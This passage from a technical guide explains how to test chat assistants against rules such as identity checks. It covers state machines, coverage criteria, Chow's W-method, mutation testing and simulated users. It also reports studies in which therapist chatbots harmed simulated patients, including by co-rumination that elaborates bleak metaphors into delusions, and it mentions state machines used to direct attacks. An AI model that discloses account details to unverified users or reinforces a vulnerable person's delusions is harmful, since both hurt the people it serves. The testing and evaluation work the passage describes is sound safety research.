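Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label. Suppose two annotators mark 100 replies as "refuses" or "discloses", and each uses both labels equally often. By chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 of the replies. If they actually agree on 85, then

κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

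They have achieved 70% of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare, as failures usually are. If two annotators each mark 95% of replies as refusals, chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. If they agree on 95 of 100 replies, kappa is only about 0.47.

### Language models as annotators

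Few testers can afford to have people label thousands of conversations, so they use language models. Several recent studies compared a model's labels with people's and measured how well people agreed with each other. *LLM-Assisted Automated Deductive Coding of Dialogue Data* (2025) did this for acts in a collection of dialogues. *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025) did it for a new set of acts, to see whether GPT-4o could apply an unfamiliar scheme. *DigitalCoach* (2026) used GPT-5.4 on conversations in which one person coaches another in using a computer. *The StudyChat Dataset* (2025) covers students' chats with ChatGPT. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) is the closest to red-teaming, as it labels what chat models do when a user disagrees with them.

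| Study | κ, model and people | κ, people only |
|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Assisted Automated Deductive Coding of Dialogue Data* | 0.87 and 0.88 | 0.95 |
| *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* | 0.82 and 0.77 | 0.84 |
| *DigitalCoach* | 0.69 | 0.79* |
| *The StudyChat Dataset*, broad labels | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| *The StudyChat Dataset*, specific labels | 0.49 | 0.54 |
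| *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* | 0.52 | 0.54 |

*Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two annotators.

The models come close to human agreement in most rows, but human agreement ranges from excellent to mediocre. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found the same pattern in 14 text-labelling studies, most clearly when it compared easy tasks with hard ones. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is also corrected for chance. In the seven studies where people agreed more, they averaged 0.61 with each other, and all but the oldest model scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, people averaged 0.28 and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. A low score may therefore mean that the definitions are vague, which a better model won't fix.

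Some results are less encouraging. *DeliChess* (2026) had Gemini 3.5 Flash label 7,667 messages from groups solving chess puzzles. The model's labels for communicative function had a kappa of 0.51 with the human labels, and the researchers concluded that it could assist trained annotators but not replace them. In *Can Large Language Models Help Multimodal Language Analysis?* (2025), models given no training examples mostly scored below 60% accuracy on dialogue acts and similar categories. Training on labelled examples raised accuracy on dialogue acts by 10 to 40 percentage points. Those models are now old, but the gain suggests that labelling a few hundred messages from the tester's own domain could be worth the effort.

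Agreement scores can also be inflated if the annotators wrote the instructions. In *The StudyChat Dataset*, two annotators revised the scheme until their agreement on the broad labels reached 0.91. When two more people labelled the same messages using the finished instructions, average agreement among all four was 0.74. On new messages, with no further discussion, it fell to 0.58. A tester should measure agreement on conversations that nobody used to write the definitions.

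### How fine the labels should be

Fine-grained labels describe more but are harder to apply. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026), a language model and one of the researchers labelled the same small sample of 85 sentences. Their agreement (kappa) rose from 0.53 with 51 kinds of speech act to 0.88 after the researchers merged these into five.

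Fine labels also make the list of tests longer. With three live states, five user acts give 15 combinations of state and act to try, and 51 acts give 153. But with only five labels, a harmless question and a dangerous one might share a label, and a tester could then tick off the combination without ever asking the dangerous one. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) face a similar choice with single queries in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, where they search for categories of query broad enough to occur in real use but narrow enough to cause failures reliably.

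A reasonable approach is to give two messages different labels only if the rule being tested treats them differently, or if the tester suspects that the target does. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) used 41 labels for persuasion strategies, and an expert who reviewed 100 of the model's choices accepted 84. Most of the 16 errors were between similar strategies, such as an appeal to emotion and an appeal to empathy. If both lead to the same next state, confusing them does not harm the state machine.

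When in doubt, it's safer to start with fine labels arranged in a hierarchy, because the tester can merge labels later without rereading the transcripts but can't split a coarse label that way. In the ISO standard, for example, a confirmation is a kind of answer. Bunt advises annotators to be as specific as they can and to use the more general label if they lack evidence for the specific one.

### Errors along a trace

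A trace needs many labels, and one mistake can spoil it. Suppose each turn needs one label, each label is right 90% of the time, and errors are independent. The probability that a ten-turn trace is entirely right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If the user's message and the target's reply each need a label, a ten-turn trace has 20 labels and the probability that all of them are right drops to about 12%. To get 90% of such traces entirely right with one label per turn, each label would have to be right about 99% of the time.

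Independence is a strong assumption, because an annotator who misunderstands an unusual user may get most of that conversation wrong and the others right. With the same average accuracy, 90% of the traces could be perfect if all the errors fell in one conversation out of ten, or none could be if every conversation contained exactly one error. A tester should therefore also check some complete traces.

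Some labelling errors matter much more than others. In the account example, if the labeller misses the message that gives the correct code, the trace stays in U and a legitimate disclosure looks like a violation. A missed switch leaves the trace in V, so a real violation looks legitimate. Rereading the conversations marked as failures would catch the first error but never the second, so the tester also has to reread a sample of those marked as passes.

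## Choosing which conversations to test

Once the states, acts and transitions are written down, a tester can derive tests almost mechanically. Each path through the machine specifies the order of the user's acts and the reply the target should give to each. In its simplest form, the account assistant has two live states, U (unverified) and V (verified). In each state, the user can ask for details (a), give the code (c) or switch accounts (s), so there are six expected transitions. Because the machine contains loops, it has infinitely many paths, so the tester needs a rule for when to stop.

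### Coverage criteria

A coverage criterion is such a rule. It names something that the tests must exercise between them. Rechtberger, Bures and Ahmed (2022), in *Overview of Test Coverage Criteria for Test Case Generation*, compare 14 common criteria for state machines, of which these matter most here:

- State coverage requires the tests to visit every state.
- Transition coverage, or 0-switch coverage, requires them to use every transition.
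- Transition-pair coverage, or 1-switch coverage, requires every pair of transitions in which one can directly follow the other.
- N-switch coverage requires every possible run of N + 1 consecutive transitions.

Each of the first three is easier to meet than the next. Tests that cover all the pairs also cover all the transitions, and tests that cover all the transitions visit all the states. Testers often call the more demanding criteria "stronger", but Rechtberger and colleagues warn that this is only an intuition. Testers can count the steps and combinations in a set of tests exactly, but the set's ability to find faults also depends on how thoroughly they carry out each step.

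### Covering the account example

For the account assistant, giving the code once visits both U and V, which is enough for state coverage. Transition coverage takes six turns, as in the conversation a, s, c, a, c, s. That conversation ends right after a switch away from a verified account, so it misses the planted fault, which is an occasional disclosure after such a switch.

The conversation s, c, a, c, s, a uses the same six transitions in a different order and ends with the request that can expose the fault. Twelve six-turn conversations cover all six transitions, and half of them include such a request. With transition coverage, finding this fault therefore depends on the order the tester happens to pick.

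Pair coverage removes that element of luck. Any of three acts can follow each of the six transitions, which makes 18 pairs, and one of the 18 is a switch out of V followed by a request for details. A conversation of n turns contains n − 1 pairs, so covering them all in one conversation takes at least 19 turns. This one does it:

a, a, s, s, a, c, s, s, c, c, s, c, a, a, c, c, a, s, a

The critical request comes last, which helps because a disclosure ends the test and would leave any later pairs uncovered. But by the final turn of this long conversation, the user has given six codes and switched accounts six times, so if the target then discloses something, the tester can't tell which part of that history mattered. Fifteen separate conversations of two or three turns cover the same 18 pairs in 39 turns. One of them is c, s, a, the shortest conversation that can expose the fault.

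Without a state machine, the tester might try every sequence of acts up to some length. The 729 six-turn sequences take 4,374 turns in all, and only 183 of them contain a request that could trigger the fault.

Longer runs catch faults that depend on a longer history, but each added transition triples the number of runs, from 18 runs of two to 54 runs of three to 162 runs of four. Suppose the assistant failed only after a second switch away from a verified account. The shortest conversation that would expose this fault is c, s, c, s, a. A tester using separate short conversations could be sure of including it only by covering all 162 runs of four transitions.

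### Chow's method

In 1973, M. P. Vasilevskii described a cleverer way to choose tests, and Tsun S. Chow published the same idea in 1978. It is called the W-method, after a set of sequences unrelated to the state W in the account example. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, which needs two ingredients.

A state cover is a set of sequences that together reach every state. For the account assistant, it contains the empty sequence, which leaves the conversation in U, and c, which leads to V. A characterisation set is a set of sequences that distinguish the states by the assistant's replies. The single act a is enough here, because the assistant should refuse in U and disclose in V.

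The tester goes to each state, performs each act there, and then uses the characterisation set to check where the conversation has ended up. Write C for the state cover, D for the characterisation set and A for the user's acts. The tests are all the sequences of the form

(a sequence from C) (at most k + 1 acts from A) (a sequence from D)

where k is the number of extra states the tester is prepared to allow for in the target. With k = 0, and after dropping tests that are merely the start of longer ones, the account example needs five conversations:

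- a, a
- s, a
- c, a, a
- c, c, a
- c, s, a

They take 13 turns in total and cover only 8 of the 18 pairs, but they include c, s, a. In the six-turn conversation that missed the fault, the tester checked only that the assistant confirmed the switch. Chow's method also checks that the assistant treats the user as unverified afterwards, which is where the fault lies. According to Rechtberger and colleagues, Chow showed in a few case studies that his method detected faults better than pair coverage did.

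The method guarantees that if a deterministic target has at most k more states than the tester's machine and passes every test, it will give the expected reply to every sequence of acts, including sequences far longer than any the tester tried.

The number of conversations needed rises quickly with k. The account example needs 5 × 3ᵏ, which is 5 with no extra states, 15 with one and 45 with two. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests for a machine with n states and m acts in general grows at most in proportion to n² × mᵏ⁺¹. The same paper describes k as a measure of the tester's uncertainty about the system under test.

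### What the guarantee assumes

*New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (Vaandrager and Melse, 2024) explains why the guarantee needs a limit on the target's number of states. No finite set of tests can rule out a target that behaves perfectly for N turns, the length of the longest test, and fails on the next one. Vaandrager and Melse also doubt that testers can justify a small limit, because each additional yes/no variable inside a program may double its number of states. A small limit is even harder to defend for a language model, which can react to anything in the transcript.

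They instead assume that every state of the target lies within k acts of a situation the tester already knows how to reach, and prove that Chow's tests also have a guarantee under this assumption. For the account example with k = 1, the 15 conversations were designed to handle targets with up to three states, but under the new assumption they handle targets with up to seven. The planted fault would satisfy the assumption if it happened every time, since the state behind it is one switch away from V.

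Some later methods that use fewer tests lose this wider guarantee. For a turnstile, one published method produces five tests that are certain to catch any faulty version with up to three states, but Vaandrager and Melse constructed a faulty version with five states that passes them all. The sequence coin, push, coin, push exposes the fault. The tests include those four events in that order only after an initial push, and the faulty turnstile behaves correctly then.

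The new assumption seems reasonable for slips such as a switch that doesn't lock the account. It is less convincing for failures that build gradually. Perez and colleagues found that offensive replies tended to become more common as hostile conversations went on.

Language models also break the requirement that the target be deterministic. Kocsis and colleagues note that when a test's output can vary between runs, the tester may have to run it several times. They extend the W-method to several kinds of machine, and their theory could in principle cover probabilistic ones, but it would then require the exact probability of each output, which a tester can only estimate by sampling.

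### Counting repetitions

A tester who runs c, s, a once can tick off the pair and still miss the planted fault four times out of five. If a fault appears with probability p on each run, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For p = 0.2, 13 runs leave a 5.5% chance of missing the fault and 14 runs leave 4.4%, so the tester needs 14. Rarer faults need many more:

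| The fault appears in | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 1 run in 2 | 5 |
| 1 run in 5 | 14 |
| 1 run in 20 | 59 |
| 1 run in 100 | 299 |

A coverage record for a chat model should therefore give the number of runs for each item, because "all 18 pairs covered" could mean one run of each pair or 300 runs of each.

Fourteen runs of the 15 short conversations take 546 turns, and fourteen runs of Chow's five take 182. The tester can use fewer turns by concentrating on the conversations where the rule can be broken. The assistant can disclose too early only when an unverified user asks for details, and three of Chow's five conversations end that way: (a, a), (s, a) and (c, s, a). Fourteen runs of those three take 98 turns, and the tester can run the other two fewer times.

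The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so each should be a new conversation. In the invented assistant, asking five times in a row after one switch would work as well as five fresh starts, because each request has the same 20% chance. But with a real model, earlier refusals stay in the transcript, and the model may repeat them.

### Planting faults to test the tests

A tester who finds no faults can't tell whether the target is good or the tests are poor. Mutation testing is one way to find out. Researchers make copies of a program, called mutants, plant one small fault in each, and count how many the tests catch. The account assistant with its planted fault is a mutant of the correct one.

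*Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots* (Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues, 2025) used mutants to compare three test generators on seven open-source chatbots. Designers build these chatbots on Google's Dialogflow platform by listing intents (the goals a user may have) and entities (types of data, such as a news topic). A test generator can therefore read the intents and entities from the design files.

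Botium, a widely used commercial tool, writes tests from those files without running the chatbot. Charm builds on Botium and rewords the user's messages, for example by translating them into another language and back. The researchers' own tool, CTG, also starts from Botium's tests, but it talks to the chatbot, tries alternative values at each step and records the actual replies. The researchers ran every test 15 times and inspected the failures by hand to find tests that were themselves wrong. They then created mutants by planting faults, such as removing an intent or renaming an entity, and discarded eight that behaved just like the original.

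| | Botium | Charm | CTG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 525 | 106 | 546 |
| Correct tests | 61% | 82% | 95% |
| Intents covered | 74% | 51% | 74% |
| Entity values covered | 26% | 26% | 47% |
| Mutants caught, out of 97 | 46 | 44 | 55 |

CTG did best overall, but the 95% figure makes its lead look larger than it is, because two chatbots account for almost four-fifths of its tests. On two others, only 57% and 60% of its tests were correct. If each chatbot counts equally, the average share of correct tests is about 88% for CTG, 83% for Charm and 74% for Botium. CTG caught the most mutants on four of the seven chatbots, tied with Charm and Botium on one, and caught fewer than Charm on two.

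Many of Botium's wrong tests ignored the state of the conversation. One test of a currency converter began with a request to convert "now into Euros", without first giving an amount. The chatbot correctly rejected the request, but the test counted this as a failure.

Intent coverage was a poor guide to the number of faults caught. Botium covered far more intents than Charm but caught only two more mutants. On the shopping chatbot, Charm covered 36% of the intents and caught 11 of 22 mutants, while the other two covered 91% and caught 10. These results aren't strong evidence against transition coverage, because intent coverage is a much weaker measure that records only whether a test has triggered each intent, regardless of what came before it in the conversation. But they are a good reason not to treat any coverage figure as a measure of fault-finding.

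All three tools also seldom triggered the chatbot's replies to messages it doesn't understand, because they generated their tests from the designers' examples of normal use. Those replies matter a great deal to a red-teamer. CTG has a further limitation for red-teaming, because it records whatever the chatbot replies as the expected answer. This helps detect later changes, but if the account assistant disclosed details too early during recording, CTG would save the violation as correct behaviour.

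*Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (Clerissi and Micucci, 2026) sets out the plan for a larger study. Publishing the plan before collecting the results makes it harder to adjust the analysis afterwards. Clerissi and Micucci plan to run five tools, including these three, on 45 chatbots from three platforms and measure coverage, mutants caught and how often the tools misjudge a reply. They hypothesize that current tools can't test such chatbots comprehensively, partly because most tools are largely limited to single exchanges. The study excludes chatbots built on language models.

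They also plan to run each test five times to see whether its result changes. If a chatbot misbehaves in 20% of runs, all five results would agree about a third of the time, and the study would miss the inconsistency.

### One transition, many wordings

Covering a transition with one sentence doesn't show that the target would respond the same way to a paraphrase. In *Assessing the Robustness of Conversational Agents using Paraphrases*, Guichard, Ruane and colleagues (2019) took messages that a chatbot already understood, replaced a word with a synonym and checked whether the chatbot still recognised the intent. They call these reworded messages divergent inputs.

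The work is deliberately restricted to agents that can be represented as an automaton, in which the user's queries are the transitions and each state triggers an action and a reply. The state such an agent reaches shows whether it has understood a message. The work excludes agents that make social conversation, so its method doesn't transfer directly to a chat model.

Their test case was an airline bot with six intents, trained on ten example messages for each. For each intent, they computed the share of reworded messages that the bot still classified correctly. With informal synonyms, the bot recognised every request to find a flight but only 36% of requests to cancel one, because it misclassified messages with verbs like "scrub" and "axe". With neutral synonyms, it recognised 72% of cancellations. A tester who tried only one ordinary sentence for cancelling a flight would have missed these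 failures.

However, a majority of four human judges accepted only 27% of the neutral paraphrases and 40% of the informal ones that the software had approved, and the researchers concluded that people should filter the candidates. When a bot misunderstands a paraphrase, the cause may be a fault in the bot or just an odd sentence.

### Coverage targets for language-model agents

*Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to agents built on language models. It presents AgentEval, which uses a graph mined from the agent's earlier conversations. For each node and edge, a language model writes a test for the limit or condition that applies there. Another model then steers a new conversation along the route required to reach that point.

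The tests aim at boundaries in the agent's policy. *AdaT²* (2026) gives the example of a banking agent that may change an account only after the user correctly provides two of four personal details, so a tester would want to try one correct detail as well as two. It also cites an experiment on AgentEval in which giving the model explicit node and edge targets produced tests that covered more distinct boundaries than giving it the conversations alone. This is modest but direct support for using a state model to spread tests across different boundaries, even when the system being tested is a language model.

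The same paper reports that between 22% and 36% of AgentEval's tests checked for behaviour that followed only from the general knowledge of the model behind the agent. Coverage can't reveal this weakness, because such a test can exercise an edge while checking for something the policy never required.

### Full coverage of a poor model

The main objection to this approach is that full coverage of a poor model is weak evidence about an open-ended target. Coverage is the share of items on the tester's own list that were tested, so the tester can raise it by shortening the list. If we delete switching from the account example, four transitions and eight pairs remain. A tester could cover all eight pairs, report 100%, and have no chance of finding the planted fault. Coverage figures from different models therefore can't be compared, and readers should be suspicious of a high figure for a very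 small model.

The objection is right about the percentage, but a tester who uses a state machine also has the list itself. A colleague who reads it can notice what it lacks, such as an act for mistyping the code, and ask why the model treats an unverified user the same way before and after a switch. This helps only if testers publish the model with the score and somebody reads it.

Testers can also use the test conversations to find some of the missing items. If the target's replies often match none of the expected acts, the model is too small for the target. The tester can count those replies and report the number next to the coverage figure.

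## Turning an abstract path into a real conversation

To run the path c, s, a (give the code, switch accounts, ask for details), a tester needs three messages that a customer could plausibly write, and each later message has to make sense after the target's last reply. Testers usually have a simulated user write these messages.

### Writing, checking and sending

Language models don't always follow instructions, so it is safer to check each message before the target sees it. Each turn then has five steps:

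1. The test program gives the simulated user the planned act, the transcript so far and any facts it needs, such as the code.
2. The simulated user writes a message.
3. A checker (a person or a program) labels the message without knowing the planned act. If the label doesn't match the plan, the simulated user tries again.
4. The target replies to the accepted message.
5. A labeller assigns an act to the reply, and the program looks up the next state.

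For c, the simulated user might write "Hi, my code is 4471", which the program can check by comparing the digits. The target confirms, and the conversation moves from U to V. For s, the simulated user might first write "How much is in my savings account?" The checker rejects this because it asks for details and only implies a switch. The second attempt, "Please switch to my savings account", passes, and the target's confirmation moves the conversation to W. For a, the simulated user writes "What's the balance?" The target should refuse. If it discloses the balance, the conversation moves to X.

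Suppose a path has three planned acts, and the simulated user performs each one correctly nine times out of ten. Without a check, 0.9³ ≈ 73% of runs would contain all three acts. With a perfect checker and one retry per message, each message would be right 99% of the time, and about 97% of runs would contain all three.

A checker can also be too strict and reject unusual wording along with messages that perform the wrong act. The target then receives only the most obvious phrasing of each request, which is the least likely to reveal a fault like the airline bot's trouble with "scrub" and "axe".

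The simulated user needs to be given the code but shouldn't be told the rule under test. If it is told that the assistant ought to refuse, it might write "I know I need a new code for this one, but what's the balance?" This message performs the right act, but it also reminds the target of the rule.

A state machine can direct attacks as well as tests. *AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) uses one with ordered phases to direct attacks.

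### When the target leaves the path

The tester controls only the user's half of the conversation. Suppose that when the user asks to switch, the target doesn't confirm but asks "Which savings account?" The account example has no such reply, and the tester has to decide what to do next:

- Stop: end the conversation and mark the path as incomplete.
- Replan: choose new acts that lead to the intended state. Here the simulated user names the account, the target confirms the switch, and the test continues with a.
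- Follow: drop the path and let the simulated user answer as a customer would, wherever the conversation goes.

Imagine 100 runs in which the target has its usual fault (one disclosure in five requests after a switch) and asks this question 20 times. Suppose that under the "follow" option, half of the customers who get the question move on to something else and never ask for details.

| Option | Runs that reach the request | Expected disclosures | What the result estimates |
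|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 80 | 16 | Failure rate on the exact path c, s, a |
| Replan | 100 | 20 | Failure rate in W, by any route |
| Follow | 90 | 18 | Share of conversations that fail with this simulated user |

Stopping and replanning both give a rate of 20% here, but their rates can differ. If asking the question makes the target forget the old code, no disclosures will follow the question. Stopping then still gives 16 out of 80, or 20%, while replanning gives 16 out of 100, or 16%. Both figures are correct, and the gap suggests that the tester should split W.

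Stopping suits a tester who wants to reproduce a known fault, but it discards conversations in which the target did something unexpected, and those may contain other faults. Replanning gives better coverage because more runs reach the item on the list. Following comes closest to ordinary use, but only if the simulated user behaves like an ordinary user. With any of these options, the report should include the number of runs that left the path.

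### A clinical study with simulated patients

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, February 2026) takes the "follow" option throughout. The study tested chatbots as therapists for simulated patients with alcohol use disorder. It gave each patient an internal state that changed after every message from the chatbot and shaped the patient's answer, rather than planning the patients' acts in advance.

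The state consists of ten psychological variables, including hopelessness, craving and motivation, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, played the patients. Each time the chatbot sent a message, it worked through five steps:

1. Interpret the message in light of the patient's beliefs and the conversation so far.
2. Update the ten variables.
3. Write down a reason for the change.
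4. Choose a way of coping, such as changing the subject or venting.
5. Write the reply.

For example, a simulated patient that believes nothing can help might take a suggestion to stop drinking altogether as an impossible demand. Its hopelessness rises from 4 to 5, it notes that the therapist ignored its struggle, and it replies distantly.

Ten variables with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible states, so nobody could cover them as one covers the account example. The researchers varied the starting points instead. They wrote 15 personas by combining five types of alcohol use disorder, which an earlier study had found in US survey data, with three levels of readiness to change. They ran the commoner types more often, which made 30 courses of therapy for each of six conditions:

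- ChatGPT Basic, a GPT-5 chat model with almost no instructions;
- ChatGPT MI, the same model with instructions for handling crises and for motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out people's own reasons to change;
- Gemini MI, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash with the same instructions as ChatGPT MI;
- the "Psychologist" persona on Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters;
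- a deliberately harmful therapist;
- an official booklet about drinking, which the patients read in instalments.

Each course had up to four weekly sessions, with at most 48 messages from each side per session. Between sessions, a language model wrote a journal of the patient's week, updated the ten variables and determined whether any of ten kinds of adverse outcome had occurred. These included relapse, dropping out of therapy and suicide. Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because dropouts and simulated suicides cut many courses short.

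Language models also completed questionnaires on the patients' behalf about their recovery and their relationship with the therapist. Other models rated the counselling technique and checked how the target responded to crises.

### Which chatbots did worst

The table shows totals over 30 courses for every condition except the harmful therapist. A psychological crisis here means the patient lost touch with reality or became severely dissociated.

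| Condition | Adverse outcomes | Psychological crises | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Basic | 217 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini MI | 262 | 2 | 1 |
| Character.AI | 268 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT MI | 362 | 12 | 1 |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 |

Surprisingly, ChatGPT had two-thirds more adverse outcomes with professional instructions than without them, a statistically significant difference. The researchers suggest that playing a therapist may have weakened the model's ordinary safeguards. The instructions made it check for danger more often during crises, but did not significantly change how often it tried to calm the situation. Only the patients of ChatGPT Basic and Gemini MI improved significantly on the recovery questionnaire. There were too few suicides to distinguish between the conditions.

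The harmful therapist was included to test the method, and it did produce significantly more adverse outcomes and dropouts. But it also produced fewer self-harm crises than the therapeutic chatbots. All its patients dropped out after the first session, and Steenstra and colleagues think most left before they could reach a crisis. Counting only crises would therefore have made the harmful therapist look safer than the therapeutic chatbots.

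The booklet's 489 adverse outcomes come to about 16 per patient in at most four weeks, which seems implausibly high for real readers of a health leaflet. The simulation may generate adverse outcomes too readily. Differences between conditions are more informative than the absolute numbers, since all the targets faced the same personas. However, Gemini played every patient, and the Gemini target had far fewer adverse outcomes than ChatGPT with the same instructions. This could be because the patient and target came from the same model family, and ruling that out would require repeating the comparison with a different model as the patient.

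The study also has no human therapists for comparison. Nine people from clinical, technical and policy jobs tried a dashboard of the results, and such a comparison was the feature they most often asked for.

### How realistic were the patients?

Steenstra and colleagues checked their simulated patients in two ways. First, they had each patient fill in standard clinical questionnaires and compared the answers with the values they had assigned. The match was close for most variables, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for hopelessness, though only 0.61 for negative beliefs about oneself. A rank correlation of 1 means both measures put the patients in the same order. But the assigned values were in the prompt when the model answered, so the match mostly shows that the model could follow its instructions.

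The second check is more convincing. Six professionals and three graduate students, all with some knowledge of treating substance use, read 30 first sessions along with the patients' profiles and journals. Their average rating for realism was 3.77 out of 5, significantly above the neutral score of 3. Ratings were highest for the journals and adverse outcomes, at 4.27, and lowest for the statement that the patient could pass for a real one, at 3.47. The raters saw no sessions with real patients, so there is no score for real sessions to compare these with.

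Their comments were more specific. Some patients sounded too dramatic, and some used clinical jargon such as "functional reward". One patient who was supposedly ready to change sounded hopeless. One rater described a "metaphor argument" in which two AIs got stuck in a loop.

That last complaint bears on one of the study's main findings. In the transcripts of psychological crises, the researchers found that the chatbot often kept elaborating on the patient's bleak metaphors until it treated them as facts. They call this co-rumination and illustrate it with the Character.AI persona. If the simulated patients used far more metaphors than real ones do, they may have provoked this failure unusually often.

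The researchers reply that realism is secondary, because a chatbot that goes along with a simulated delusion could presumably do the same with a real one. That is a good argument that the failure is possible, as long as a real person might write something similar, but it doesn't help estimate how often the failure would happen.

### Measuring only before and after

An earlier study, *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025), measured simulated patients at the beginning and end of a conversation. GPT-4o played patients with depression, delusions or psychosis, each with a structured profile of beliefs and ways of coping. They talked to four popular Character.AI characters, all menacing or domineering. From the third round of each ten-round conversation, a separate program called the dialog manager checked whether the current topic was exhausted and, if so, introduced another. It also nudged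 conversations towards sensitive subjects, so the results don't describe what happens when users choose their own topics.

The patients took a standard mental-health test before and after each conversation. The deterioration rate is the share of conversations after which the score was worse:

| Test | First chat style | Second chat style |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | 34% | 45% |
| Delusions | 92% | 95% |
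| Psychosis | 48% | 40% |

These figures count any worsening, even by one point. In the second style, one character, a manipulative chief executive, made depression scores worse in all 24 conversations, but by a clinically meaningful amount in only seven. The experiment also had no harmless conversation partner for comparison. Over 90% of patients became more delusional whichever style a character used, and many of them might have done so after a harmless conversation too.

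Two tests also can't show which reply caused the harm. The clinical study's turn-by-turn record can at least identify the message after which hopelessness rose. But the patient model generates that record to describe the character it is playing, and nothing outside the model confirms it.

### Keeping the state outside the language model

Two simulators from 2026 model the patient's state separately from writing the patient's replies. Both address a common complaint about simulated clients, which *PATIENTACT* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes as excessive cooperation. The clients reveal too much too soon, accept whatever the therapist suggests and solve their problems in a single session. Tests with such clients make AI therapists look better than they are. One cause is that the prompt usually contains the client's whole life story, which the model then tends to tell.

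In *PATIENTACT*, the writing model receives a memory only when the client trusts the therapist enough to share it. Trust is a number from 1 to 4 that starts at 2.5 and can rise or fall by 0.25 or 0.5 after each exchange. Each memory has a trust threshold. A memory with a threshold of 3.5 would become available after four slightly encouraging exchanges, and one serious blunder would then undo two of those four increases. If the therapist asks about a memory too early, the software withholds it and can signal that the topic is uncomfortable. The software chooses the client's emotional reaction and behaviour before the model writes the reply. If the behaviour is resistance, the software also chooses its form, such as short answers or a change of subject.

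Sabour and colleagues compared *PATIENTACT* with three other simulators in 15-turn conversations with the same AI therapist. Three people with a background in psychology rated each of 80 conversations on a five-point scale. *PATIENTACT* scored 4.15 for realism and 3.82 for the quality of its resistance. The highest scores among the other three were 3.52 and 3.15. Patient-Ψ, the framework on which Qiu and colleagues built their patients, came second on realism.

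The researchers then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. When they put the whole profile back in the prompt, the resistance score fell from 3.82 to 2.78. Without the trust thresholds, the score for how naturally the client disclosed information fell from 4.15 to 3.22. This is good evidence for withholding information from the writing model until it is needed, although it comes only from depression and anxiety cases.

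A language model that rated the same conversations was a poor substitute for the human raters. On all five measures, people preferred the full system to a version that skipped the choice of reaction and behaviour, while the model gave the reduced version higher ratings.

*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating decisions from wording. One component tracks the patient's state, and another learns from feedback which behaviour to choose next. Each of the 672 possible behaviours combines one of 7 feelings, 4 attitudes to the clinician, 8 kinds of reply and 3 levels of strength. The language model only puts the chosen behaviour into words. Each hidden fact stays out of the model's prompt until the clinician has earned enough trust and met a condition specific to that fact.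 Further checks look for replies that leak hidden information or depart from the chosen behaviour, much like the checker in the account example.

The project, which is meant to train psychiatrists, is still in progress and reports no results. But a red-teamer could use the same design and replace the learned choice of behaviour with a planned path. The simulated user would then get the code only when the plan calls for c, so it couldn't reveal the code early.

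It's still an open question whether more realistic simulated users find more faults. Sabour and colleagues say they didn't test whether their simulator makes evaluations of AI therapists more accurate.

### When to reject a simulator

A simulated user's mistakes can raise or lower the measured failure rate. If it never asks again after a refusal, the tester will miss faults that appear only on the second or third request. If it always names the account in full, the target never has to work out what "the other one" means. If it drifts from its role, the test covers a different population of users. If it invents a code, the target may rightly reject the code, but the trace will show a correct code and an unjustified refusal.

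In *PresenceBench*, Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues (2026) set a rule for such cases in advance. Their benchmark measures how well chat models adapt to a description of the user's current state, such as how focused the user is. In six of its scenarios, a simulated user had a task, some private facts and rules about when to disclose them. Under this rule, the simulator fails if a human reviewer raises a severe concern and an audit then confirms that the simulator got a fact wrong or broke its protocol.

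The audit confirmed that the researchers' own simulator had failed. It had invented details of a credential and a timestamp, and had explicitly mentioned the oracle, which a real user would not know about. The researchers therefore treated results that depended on the simulator's behaviour, such as how many turns it took to finish a task, as diagnostic only. They kept people's ratings of the recorded conversations, which made up 120 of the 599 rated pairs, but also reported the results without them. Excluding these ratings left the overall pattern unchanged, but the number of statistically clear improvements over a model's ordinary replies fell from three out of eight to two.

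This treatment seems sensible because a person can still judge whether a reply to an odd user message was good, but the number of turns depends directly on what the user does.

Rejecting a simulator after one confirmed violation is practical with six scenarios, but almost any simulator would fail that rule over thousands of conversations. A tester working at that scale could discard individual conversations with invented facts and reject the simulator only if their share exceeds a limit. The tester should set that limit, and decide what counts as a violation, before looking at which conversations failed, because afterwards it would be easy to blame the simulated user for any embarrassing result.

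## Learning the state machine from observed conversations

So far, the tester has written the state machine by hand. This works for an assistant with one rule, but an airline's booking assistant may have dozens of steps, and an outside tester can't read its instructions. An algorithm can instead work out the states from conversations. In the two classical approaches, the algorithm either chooses what to ask the system next or works from recorded conversations.

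### Learning by asking

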